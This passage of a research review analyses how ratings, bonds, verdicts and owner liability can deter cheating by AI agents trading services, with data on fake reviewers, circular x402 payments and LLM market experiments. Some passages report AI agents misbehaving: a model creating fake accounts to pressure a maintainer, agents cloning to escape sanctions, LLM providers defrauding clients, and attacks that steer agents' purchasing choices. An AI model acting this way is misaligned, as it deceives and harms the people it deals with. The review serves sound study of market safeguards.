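| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
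| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The last row is so low because posting a rating costs only a transaction fee, and the typical agent needs just one more top rating to pass 90. If ratings stop at 100, an agent with n ratings that average m needs

k = n(90 − m) ÷ (100 − 90)

extra ratings of 100, rounded up. Five ratings that average 84 take three more, or less than a cent on Base. The $4 that a sham sorting job saves would pay for nearly 1,500 ratings there.

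The contract accepts almost any number as a rating, including negative numbers and numbers above 100, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a rival could have brought that average to zero with a single rating of about −155,000. Using the median would remove this weakness with no real drawback, since an attacker would then need about half of all the ratings to control the result. De Rossi and colleagues' draft warns against unfiltered averages and expects clients to choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to help them choose do not exist yet.

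Agents may also create the false accounts themselves. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

A seller doesn't even need a record to attract buyers if agents choose by description. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports experiments in which agents picked from a shortlist of paid services. One listing with a carefully written description was chosen up to 71.8% of the time. In a separate test, five listings from one fake seller together received 60.2% of the choices.

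### Whether the flagged reviewers are fake

Wallets can share a funder for legitimate reasons. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that companies managing wallets for their customers' agents often fund them all from one account. On a blockchain, such a company looks the same as one person with many fake wallets. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange could also look linked. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, but the method they describe does not exclude exchanges or wallet companies that pay from ordinary accounts.

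In Xiong and colleagues' data, 770 ratings on Base came with a proof of payment. The method flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same rate as for ratings without proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs mean little, since anyone can type one in. But 669 of the 770 point to real payments, nearly all of them through one escrow service, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings refer to real payments. Some of those reviewers may have been paying themselves, while others may have been ordinary customers whose accounts a shared platform had funded.

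Other evidence points more clearly to fabrication. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote about three-quarters of all ratings, including 6,295 in a single day. The flagged total leaves out the Base wallets because they received their money through a smart contract, so the method misses some fakes.

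The percentages are best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of money. The true share of fake reviewers could be lower or higher. A client doesn't need the exact figure to decide whether to trust these scores, because the evidence is missing and a rating costs very little however the reviewers are grouped. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses, so they can't have bought anything that way from the agents they rated.

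Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the ratings flagged as fake raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about nine on BNB Smart Chain. Much of the activity on BNB Smart Chain looks like automatic filling of an empty register with the same score of 70, rather than promotion of particular agents.

### Payments that go in a circle

Counting only ratings from reviewers who paid helps only if the payments are real, and most x402 payments seem not to be purchases between independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder or had addresses too similar to be a coincidence, without linking unrelated groups through exchanges. They then sorted the payments by where the money went.

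| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and payee belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the payee is outside any group that includes the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Nearly all the self-payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a hub. The hub received about $416,000 and returned 98.3% of it to the account that had funded the wallets.

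Genuine trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only the unattributed money that demonstrably reached an advertised service, while the upper figure counts everything that could not be proved fictitious. The range is wide because a blockchain shows that money moved but not whether anyone delivered anything. Some internal payments may belong to honest companies that manage their customers' wallets, but these would still not be sales between strangers. Even if every group that rests on only one kind of evidence gets the benefit of the doubt, fictitious and internal payments make up 72% of the total.

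The count of more than 100 million payments, which *A402* presented as a sign of adoption, is weak evidence of how much agents buy from one another. Fabricating payments was nearly free, because facilitators, the services that submit x402 payments to the blockchain, cover the transaction fees of about a quarter of a cent per payment. Fabricated payments also moved services up in rankings based on number of payments. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator started charging for each payment, and volume began its largest sustained fall of the period. Some of the biggest groups were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not be the only cause.

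### Payments that do not match the service

Even a genuine payment may not show what the client bought. Ling, Chen and colleagues point out in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) that the client's signature on an x402 payment covers the seller, the amount and an expiry time, but not the item. In all 100 trials, a payment signed for one item unlocked another at the same price. Of the 868 hosts in a public catalogue, 38% offered items interchangeable in this way. If a simple lookup and a sorting job cost the same, a provider could therefore attach the receipt for the lookup to a rating for sorting.

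Payments and deliveries also don't always match. Li and colleagues reused one payment to obtain 248 deliveries from a live service. They also showed that a client can pay and get only an error message. This happens when someone sees the client's signed payment on its way to the server and submits it to the blockchain first, which makes the seller's own attempt fail. A verifier that checked only the blockchain would count this as a successful sale.

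*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* also tested a production AI service that charges by the amount of text it generates. The researchers sent 50 requests at once, with a spending allowance too small to cover them. The service answered all 50 but collected payment for only four, losing about 98% of what it was owed.

Most of these flaws have ordinary fixes. If the client's signature also covers a hash of its request, the payment can't unlock anything else. If the server records each payment before it delivers, nobody can use the payment twice. Waiting for the blockchain to confirm a payment prevents most unpaid deliveries but makes delivery somewhat slower. These fixes would let a record link each rating to one job and one payment, though they don't show that the delivered work was good.

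### The price of a rating backed by payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 require such a link, or at least show clients how many ratings have one. A cheat could still meet that requirement by paying itself. Suppose it buys a $10 sorting job from its own provider and loses 1.7% of the money along the way, as the largest internal group on x402 did. A fake rating then costs 17 cents instead of a quarter of a cent, but the $4 from one sham would still pay for about 24 fake ratings.

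A marketplace can make fake ratings even more expensive by charging a nonrefundable fee on each job. With a 5% fee on a $10 job, a fake rating costs 50 cents and 100 of them cost $50. Honest traders pay the same fee, and if the provider bears it, it takes an eighth of the provider's $4 profit. A deposit that reviewers lose after a successful dispute would spare honest reviewers, but somebody would then have to judge whether a rating was honest.

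Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. A client can apply this limit with almost no effort, and it works against anyone who fails to hide the shared funder. But it would put honest customers of a large wallet company at a disadvantage, because their thousands of opinions might count as one.

### Limits on trust in unknown accounts

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, take another approach and limit what clients can lose to fake accounts without trying to identify them. Each agent trusts certain others up to a stated amount of money. A payment then works as follows:

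1. The client finds one or more chains of trust that lead from itself to the provider.
2. A contract checks that the chains have enough unused trust to cover the whole payment. If they do, it pays the provider and reserves that trust.
3. If the client reports good work, the contract releases the trust and adds a direct link from client to provider, equal to the payment.
4. If the client reports bad work, the contract permanently removes the reserved trust.
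5. If the client reports nothing before a deadline, the contract releases the trust and adds none.

At any moment, the money that honest clients have at risk with dishonest providers can't exceed the total amount that honest agents trust those providers with. If two honest agents each trust a cheat with $10, the limit is $20. The cheat can create thousands of accounts that vouch for one another, but every chain of trust from an honest client to those accounts must still pass through one of the two agents who trust the cheat. Adding 10,000 fake accounts in simulations did not change the limit. Under rules that only added up good ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts.

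A newcomer can buy its first trust from one of the network's founding accounts by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. For the sorting provider, $10 would allow one job at a time. If the provider delivers a fake result and the client reports it, the provider has made $8 on the job and lost the $10 fee. An honest provider earns the fee back in three jobs.

The main drawback is that the system rejects honest trade when trust is scarce. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transfers and tried 100 payments. In 44 of them, the two parties lacked enough trust by any route. Even with the most generous search limits, the system approved only 50. It approved nearly all payments in simulated networks with many more links, so the problem may shrink as a market grows, but the existing market is sparse. Approving a common payment also costs between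 4 and 21 cents, which is bearable on a $10 job but would take up to 70% of the price of a 30-cent one.

Dishonest clients can also do damage, because a false report of bad work removes trust between honest agents along the chain. Capping the length of chains limits this damage. If chains have at most six links, each dollar a dishonest client pays to honest providers can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents.

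The system also depends on clients noticing bad work in time. If a client discovers the random labels after the deadline, the contract has already restored the provider's trust, and the provider can cheat the next client. The limit caps losses at any one moment, not the total over a year, and it rises as a provider earns good reports. A provider that has satisfied 100 sorting clients has gained another $1,000 of trust, enough to cheat on 100 prepaid jobs at once.

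## Whether a penalty can hurt an agent that can be replaced

Suppose a verdict against a provider is correct and public. Those who rely on shared records expect the verdict to be enough of a penalty, because a provider that expects 20 more sorting jobs has about $80 of profit to lose. Those who want bonds or liable owners reply that the provider loses the $80 only if it can't get the same jobs under another name. Software can create a new identity on a public blockchain at little cost. If clients treat the new name as they treated the old one before the verdict, the record adds nothing to L in the honesty condition. The provider also has no reason to pay an $11 judgment when it can abandon the name that owes the money.

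### The price of a new name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem when online auctions and forums were new. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name. Some players leave each round, newcomers replace them, and anyone can take a new name for free.

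If names were permanent, players could deter cheating by cheating anyone who had wrongly cheated in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players can still cooperate if newcomers must cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them, because a cheat who changes names would have to go through this again. If one player in ten leaves each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. If one in five leaves, it falls to about 0.89, so free name changes do more damage in a market with many newcomers.

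Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be enough better off than newcomers to outweigh the gain from cheating, and honest newcomers share the disadvantage because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If a large market trusted newcomers only after rounds without cheating, it would almost never trust them, because somebody cheats in almost every round, if only by accident. Starting newcomers on small jobs is also less efficient than charging them dues, because nobody receives the value of the trade they miss.

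A marketplace can charge the dues openly as an entry fee. In the sorting job, the penalty must be about $23.50 if the verifier checks one job in five. The escrow supplies $10 of that, so a new name would have to cost about $13.50. An honest newcomer would need more than three jobs to earn that back, so a provider that wanted to do only two or three would stay out. Friedman and Resnick add that a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may exclude honest people with little money.

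A $13.50 bond deters the same sham, and an honest provider gets it back. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds only in a footnote, because somebody has to decide when a player forfeits one, and people on the internet often distrust central authorities. A market with reliable verdicts already has a trusted way to decide, so a bond seems better than a fee for any provider that can raise the money.

### Names that nobody can replace

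Friedman and Resnick prefer a third remedy, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one such name for each area of activity, without learning which name belongs to whom. For an agent's owner, it would work like this:

1. The owner creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and disguises the public one, much like sealing it in an envelope.
2. The owner signs the request with a key tied to their real identity.
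3. The intermediary checks that this person has no identifier in that area yet, then signs the disguised key without seeing it.
4. The owner removes the disguise. The agent can now show trading partners a signed key that nobody can trace to the owner.

Honest traders have good reason to use such a name, because it shows that they can't return under another one. Newcomers who use one no longer have to accept worse terms until they are trusted, since a returning cheat would have to use an ordinary name that others distrust. If one name covered all agent trade instead of a single area, a bad verdict would follow the owner everywhere, but competitors could also see everything the owner's agents buy and sell.

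The intermediary has to count people rather than programs, because an owner can copy a program at will. If companies can also obtain identifiers, a new identifier costs as much as registering a new company. That cost may be enough to protect a $10 job but not a $10,000 one. People also borrow identities. According to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2009), regulators ordered a Texas coach company off the road over an unpaid $2,380 safety fine, and its owner registered a new company in a daughter's name.

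### When betrayal pays

Friedman and Resnick's players can gain the same amount from cheating whatever their record. In a real market, clients give more work and more money to an agent with a good name. Gatta and colleagues build this into their model, which works as follows:

1. An agent's record has a level, meaning how good its ratings are, and a maturity, meaning how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1.
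2. The record determines how much activity clients bring to the agent in each period. In the numerical version, activity is the square root of level times maturity. A perfect rating with a maturity of 0.04 therefore attracts only a fifth of the maximum.
3. An honest agent earns a fee on this activity and pays for the quality of its work, which affects its later ratings.
4. An agent that betrays its clients takes a large share of the activity at once, loses any bond, and pays a reset cost.
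5. It then starts again, either under a new name with almost no record or under its old name with a damaged one.

The agent compares the value of all its future profits under each choice. The comparison is simplest when a single period barely changes the record. Staying honest then pays if

(φ − ab)v/(1 − β) ≥ (θ − b)v − κ + βW

Here v is the activity per period, φ is the fee as a share of v, θ is the share of v that the agent can steal, and b is the bond as a share of v. Tying up one dollar for one period costs a, and a dollar of profit next period is worth β today. The reset cost is κ, and the value of starting again is W.

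In their baseline, the agent earns a 6% fee and can steal 70% of the activity. If the maximum activity is $1,000 per period, the reset cost is $50 and a new name attracts $10 of activity. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from a market. Without a bond, the formula gives these values:

| Activity per period | Honest, β = 0.9 | Betray, β = 0.9 | Honest, β = 0.95 | Betray, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
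| $100 | $60 | $25 | $120 | $31 |
| $500 | $300 | $305 | $600 | $311 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | $1,200 | $661 |

At β = 0.9, betrayal is more profitable than honesty once clients bring the agent more than about $446 per period. Each extra $100 of activity adds $70 to what the agent can steal but only $60 to the value of its future fees, so a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting. At β = 0.95, each extra $100 adds $120 in future fees, and betrayal is never more profitable. In general, temptation rises with reputation if θ(1 − β) is greater than φ. Gatta and colleagues link β to how often clients arrive, so an agent with frequent customers has more reason to stay honest than one that waits weeks between jobs.

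They also solved the full model by computer. The boundary between honesty and betrayal almost matches the formula when each period's new information has a weight of only 0.1 percent in the record. As records change faster, the match gets worse, and temptation no longer consistently rises or falls as reputation improves.

Betrayal was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to take a new name than when it could keep its old one. The old name has lower ratings, but its maturity still attracts clients. A marketplace should therefore remove a condemned agent's maturity as well as lower its average rating. Otherwise, an agent that can choose between names will use whichever is worth more.

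### A bond that works together with a record

The same formula shows how much a record can reduce the bond. Suppose tying up a dollar costs three cents per period and β is 0.9. An agent with $1,000 of activity then needs a bond of about $80 if it plans to stay in the market, but about $660 if it is secretly about to leave permanently. *AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in AI markets, similarly finds that the required stake falls as the expected loss of future revenue grows.

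Suppose clients have given an agent $200 that it could keep, and rebuilding its name would cost it $50 in lost trade. The agent would gain $150 by taking the money, so a bond of about $150 cancels the gain if the verdict is certain. If a verifier checks every job, catches 90% of betrayals and condemns 5% of honest work, the total penalty from lost trade and the bond must be about $235, which requires a bond of about $185.

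The bond may have to grow as the agent succeeds. Suppose a year later clients trust it with $2,000, and rebuilding its reputation would cost $400. Its reputation is much better, but it now needs a $1,600 bond to cover the difference. Clients could instead limit the combined amount it holds for them to $400 and require no bond.

Some designs are more lenient towards participants with good records. In *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, a human auditor who votes against the consensus is less likely to lose money if their past votes were correct. This protects careful auditors from bad luck, and it makes sense if every auditor would gain about the same from a wrong vote. It would be risky if a good record let an agent steal more money.

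Bonds also prevent some honest trade. Tying up $150 for a week costs about 29 cents at 10% a year. If profits on honest jobs are spread evenly between $0 and $4, the bond makes about 7% of them not worth doing. For a small provider that can borrow only at 100% a year, the bond costs $2.88 and makes 72% of them not worth doing. A provider with $600 can also have no more than four of these jobs open at once, however good its work is.

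A larger bond may lead even honest providers that can afford it to do worse work. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the bond never makes an agent that always stays honest invest more in quality, and may make it invest less. A larger bond makes each extra dollar of business less profitable, so good ratings are worth less to the agent. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents betrayal.

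### Copies and updated models

So far, the agent that cheats has also been the one penalized, but with software these can be different agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, like a "phoenix company" that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. The paper suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance.

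Suppose an owner runs 100 copies of a sorting agent, each under its own name, and each name is worth $50 in future trade. If one copy cheats, the owner risks $50. If all 100 copies share one record, the owner risks $5,000 when any of them cheats. But if each copy holds $200 of clients' money, the owner can take $20,000 at once and lose only $5,000 in future trade. A shared record therefore deters occasional cheating better than separate records do, but it doesn't deter an owner who plans one large theft.

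After an update, the agent that bears a penalty may no longer behave like the one that earned it. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats an agent's identity, memory and code as the lasting agent and its model as a replaceable part, so a debt or a bad verdict stays with the agent when its model changes. The design also has to prevent two machines from each acting as the sole authority for one identity, or one copy could run up debts while the other kept trading.

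Good verdicts are harder to carry over to a new model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same persona, memories and rules, then tested over 5,760 runs whether the models would follow workplace rules under pressure. Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Swapping GLM for DeepSeek made no clear difference. Swaps involving Gemma did, though the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was only just significant.

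A move from Gemma to GLM would more than double the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. A client would need roughly 200 verdicts on the new model to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. Asking the agent would not help, since the answers from every model in every run promised strong compliance. The test used multiple-choice questions from one benchmark. It also swapped models from different families, so an ordinary update may have a smaller effect.

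After an agent is updated, it makes sense to discount its earlier passes but keep every unpaid judgment against it. Otherwise, an owner could clear the agent's debts just by changing the model.

### When the owner's incentives matter

A penalty deters only if it affects whoever decides how the agent behaves. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not value money by default, so it is unclear how a fine would deter them. Developers could build agents that care about their own money, but such agents would have a conflict of interest with their principals.

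For many agents, it matters little whether a penalty can hurt the agent itself, because the owner chooses the model, writes the instructions and keeps the profits. If the owner plans the cheating, or if it is a predictable result of the owner's choices, the penalty needs to reach the owner. A fine on the agent's wallet may not, since an owner who empties the wallet every night can lose only one day's earnings. A bond reaches the owner if the owner supplied the money, and a bad record does if the owner can't get another name.

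An agent's own response to a penalty matters more when it runs for months without supervision and its owner could not have foreseen or prevented what it did. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" identity, which ties an action to a human, and "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another. They argue that law will need both, because punishing the wrong agent won't deter the one that misbehaved. In their opening story, some of the agents involved in a network break-in had shut down months before the investigators arrived. Their A-corp is meant to give the agents still running a shared stake in obeying the law, which works only if they plan ahead and need the company's money for their goals.

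*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) combines several of these penalties. Agents would post a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks and lose it to the victim or an insurance pool after an adverse verdict. Every agent, including any that other agents help create, would also have an identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Owners could then not escape liability by copying an agent, unless they had hidden behind a shell company.

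| | Bond | Record | Owner liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can take | The deposit | Profit lost while rebuilding a name | The owner's assets, subject to limited liability |
| How quickly | As soon as the verdict is final | Over the following weeks or months | Often after months or years in court |
| From whom | Whoever supplied the deposit | Whoever would have received the future profit | The registered person or company |
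| How a cheat escapes | By stealing more than the deposit | By changing names or leaving the market | By using a shell company, a borrowed identity or a distant country |

For a $10 job, a small bond or a record that is costly to start is probably enough. When an agent holds thousands of dollars, a record alone is risky because the agent may be about to leave, and a full bond may cost too much. A liable owner can cover the rest if the client can find one with assets.

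### Data on agents that return

The most useful missing figure is how often condemned agents return under new names. This is hard to measure even where registration is compulsory. Some US trucking companies re-register to hide a bad safety record, and GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) examined how common these "chameleon carriers" were. Bill text from the House Transportation Committee (May 2026) would have GAO estimate their number again and report how prevalent they have been since 2012.

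To estimate how often condemned agents return under new names, researchers could look for new names that share a funding wallet, web address or code with a condemned one. This carries the same risk of errors as the search for fake reviewers. They would also need to compare the return rate with how often honest agents change names.

Researchers can estimate what it costs a cheat to change names, without identifying any cheats, by measuring how quickly ordinary newcomers gain business. If a provider earned $40 a day before it was condemned, and newcomers reach that level steadily over ten days, changing names costs it about $200 in lost profit. If they take 100 days, it costs about $2,000. The cost may be lower for a cheat that buys false ratings, which can cost less than a cent each. Comparing the cost of changing names with the money that clients leave in an agent's hands would show how large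 a bond the agent needs.

A marketplace could also test the effect by randomly assigning newcomers different refundable deposits and comparing how often they deliver shams. If those with larger deposits did so less often, that would show that deposits reduce cheating, but not whether they deter cheats or keep them out. To separate these two effects, the marketplace could recruit providers first and then waive part of the deposit for a random subset.

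## Whether verdicts change what AI agents do

The honesty condition predicts what a provider will do if it wants money and can work out its chances. An AI agent may not fit that description. Its training or instructions may lead it to sort the documents properly even when cheating would pay, and it may also cheat when the penalty makes cheating a losing choice.

Some researchers therefore put more hope in agents' dispositions, meaning their settled tendencies to deal fairly or unfairly whether or not anyone checks. A well-disposed provider does good work even on a market report that no verifier can judge. It also does good work from the start, whereas a verdict arrives after the client has missed its deadline. Huang, Tharas and colleagues proved in 2026 that when contracts are incomplete, no set of rules can fully close the gap between what selfish agents achieve and the best possible outcome.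 According to Ng and Shen's summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents that care about the group's welfare can close it. In Hart's example, a mine that cared whether the power plant ran well would not deliver coal full of ash, even if the contract allowed it.

Others would arrange the trade so that cheating is impossible, for example by having a neutral program swap both sides' goods at once. Then nobody has to detect cheating, and no honest provider is penalized because of a false alarm.

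### Repairs that the client cannot judge

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play every part in a market for expert services. Four providers compete for four clients, with these payoffs in simulated dollars:

- Each client has a big or a small problem, with equal chances, and only the provider can tell which. Solving it is worth $10 to the client.
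- A full repair costs the provider $6 and fixes either problem. A cheap repair costs $2 and fixes only a small one.
- Each provider posts a price for each repair. The client pays even if its problem remains.
- A client that stays out of the market earns $1.60, and a provider without clients earns nothing.

With no rules, a selfish provider always makes the cheap repair and charges for the full one. Clients that expect this will pay at most $3, because the cheap repair works only half the time. Each client then earns $2 on average and each provider $1, for a total of $12 per round.

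Under verifiable treatment, the client sees which repair it received, so the provider must charge the price of that repair. A provider that charges $3 and $7 makes $1 on either repair and has no reason to choose the wrong one. Clients then earn $5 each, and the total doubles to $24. Under liability, the provider has to solve the problem, and the predicted total is also $24.

Erlei and Meub first ran 600 one-round markets. With no rules, clients stayed away unless providers were instructed to maximise the two sides' joint payoff. Under verifiable treatment, providers with no stated goal charged about $4 for the cheap repair and $7 for the expensive one, which made the cheap repair more profitable. Every client came anyway, although the visit was worth only about $1. Selfish providers charged about $5 and $9, which removed the reason to cheat, yet no client came. Under liability, every client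 came, and providers without generous instructions overcharged them whenever they could.

Each of the longer markets lasted 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination of rules and instructions. In markets with reputation, a client could recognise a provider it had used before but could not see how that provider had treated others. The table gives the share of big problems that providers left unsolved and the total income per round. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The table omits people's incomes because that experiment also paid idle providers.

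| Providers | No rules | No rules, with reputation | Verifiable treatment | Verifiable treatment, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 99.8%, $14.60 | 86.7%, $20.18 | 100%, $8.04 | 99.4%, $15.15 |
| Maximise own payoff | 100%, $15.23 | 100%, $9.75 | 97%, $9.86 | 100%, $12.57 |
| Care only about fairness | 1.7%, $22.17 | 4.6%, $21.41 | 0.2%, $19.57 | 2.3%, $21.00 |
| Maximise joint payoff | 6.4%, $21.66 | 3.4%, $21.44 | 3.3%, $23.46 | 12.5%, $21.24 |
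| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |

The large differences in income in the first two rows, which Erlei and Meub attribute to reputation and verifiability, seem to come mostly from chance in which problems the clients had. If every client comes and every big problem stays unsolved, a round produces $12 on average. An income of $20.18 therefore requires that far more than half of the clients had small problems. With an even split between small and big problems, the reported rates of trade and fraud would give between $10 and $13 in all eight cells. The fraud rates are better evidence, and they changed very little.

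A single sentence of instructions reduced the share of unsolved problems far more than either institution did, from nearly all to an eighth or less. This is the best evidence for the view that dispositions matter most. However, outside the liability condition, the prompt included a reminder that providers had no legal obligation to solve the problem, which may have encouraged some of the default model's fraud.

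The experiment provides much less evidence about penalties. An unsolved problem always meant that the provider had made the cheap repair, so a client could tell afterwards that it had been cheated. With reputation, the client could then have avoided that provider, but clients mostly looked at prices and kept returning to providers that had cheated them. Providers lost almost nothing by cheating, so the honesty condition predicts their fraud.

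The program enforced liability by removing the option of giving the cheap repair to a client with a big problem, so liability did not test penalties either. Providers never had to choose between honest work and the risk of an adverse verdict, a choice they would face under the legal liability discussed earlier.

Owners also care about profit, which may lead them to drop agents with good dispositions. With no rules, providers that maximised the joint payoff lost between $0.82 and $1.06 per round, and few owners would keep running them. This changed somewhat in the verifiable treatment, where fair-minded providers earned $0.85 to $1.15 per round, compared with $0.54 to $0.85 for selfish ones, although the two kinds never competed in the same market.

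A client also needs a way to know a provider's instructions. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment by Erlei in which people who cared about their clients could outcompete selfish rivals by delegating to an AI agent whose objective was visible to everyone. When the objective was hidden, clients trusted AI providers less than human ones. So strangers who want to rely on good dispositions when they trade still need something they can check, such as an attestation of the provider's model and prompt.

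### Eighteen traders and a court

Ng and Shen tested penalties more directly, in a barter market of 18 agents that all ran on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make one of three goods. It loses 1 unit of utility for each item it makes and gains 3 units for each item it consumes of the other two goods. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen instructed every agent to treat its own utility as its only goal.

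The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. After round 50, Ng and Shen began adding trolls, programs that always cheat, until 16 of the 34 participants were trolls. The scores below are the average utility the other agents accumulated.

| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50 (no trolls) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the swap if both sides ask it to | 359 | 1,556 |
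| Network rewiring | Agents can drop partners and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program detects frequent cheats, then warns, fines and suspends them | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn one another | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Both sides sign, and a breach costs 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 1,105 |
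| Judicial | Victims can file complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

The judicial condition most closely resembles trade based on verdicts. A victim pays 1 to file a complaint, and an adjudicator checks it against the public ledger of trades. A guilty agent pays 5, of which the victim receives 3. An agent that files a false complaint is fined a further 2. Ng and Shen say the result was poor because the fee and the fine deterred victims from complaining, so cheats rarely faced the adjudicator.

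That can only be part of the explanation. A victim with a valid complaint gains a net 2 by filing, and filing is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 60%. With every trade recorded on a ledger, that chance should be close to 100%, so agents that avoided the court for fear of the fine were misjudging their own interests.

A market with an unused court should also do about as well as one without a court. But in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived, agents in the judicial condition scored 206, compared with 318 for communication alone. The gap totals about 2,000 units across the 18 agents. Each complaint costs the agents 3 units in total, whether it succeeds or fails, so fees and penalties could explain the gap only if agents filed about 670 complaints, or 13 per round. Ng and Shen don't report the number of complaints. The court may have made agents trade less or cheat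 more, or this run may have gone badly by chance.

Chance could explain these differences because each condition ran only once. When Ng and Shen later attacked the mediated market with trolls that could send persuasive messages, the first version of the attack raised honest agents' utility by 14%, and the most damaging version lowered it by 13.3%. If single runs can vary that much, the order of the conditions in the middle of the table means little. The judicial score is 30% below that of communication alone, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

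Governance also penalises cheats after the fact, but nobody has to complain. A program issues a warning when, for example, an agent cheats in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds. It then imposes fines of 2, 4 and 6, followed by a three-round suspension. Before the trolls arrived, agents did as well as with communication alone, and in the last 50 rounds they did 13% better. Fines cannot deter a troll, so suspensions probably made the difference. A verdict can therefore protect a market by removing cheats, even if it deters nobody.

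Identifying trolls took much longer with the reputation score. Every newcomer started with a perfect score of 1, and each new trade counted for only a tenth of the score. A troll had to cheat seven times before its score fell below one half.

Agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due (21.3%), even though each breach carried an automatic penalty of 6. For a contract to deliver one item, that penalty is twice what the item is worth to whoever consumes it, so breaching on purpose makes no sense. Some breaches may have come from trolls, and others from agents that promised more than they had made. Ng and Shen do not separate these causes. A larger penalty would reduce only deliberate cheating by agents that respond to penalties.

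Mediation did best partly because it was free and took only one extra step. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades, and nobody cheated in the others. But the mediator's task was easy because all items of a good were the same. In the sorting job, a mediator could exchange $10 and a batch of files simultaneously, and the client could still get random labels. To prevent that, the mediator would have to check the labels before releasing the money, which is escrow with a verifier. The liability rule in the repair market worked because the program had access to each client's true problem. Most services need an accurate verdict before payment to make cheating impossible.

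### Penalties that are certain

Other experiments give more support to the theory. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models on four small games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models achieved these shares of the possible gain from cooperation:

| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain |
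|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners also visible | 23% |
| Reputation, with only partners' own history visible | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

A contract in these games attaches payments to actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, but if one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players agree that a cheater must pay the other player 2 points, cheating a cooperator yields only 1 point, less than cooperating would. The payment works like a penalty based on a verdict that is never wrong. The models wrote the contracts themselves and mostly kept to them, so AI agents can respond to a penalty when it is certain and easy to understand.

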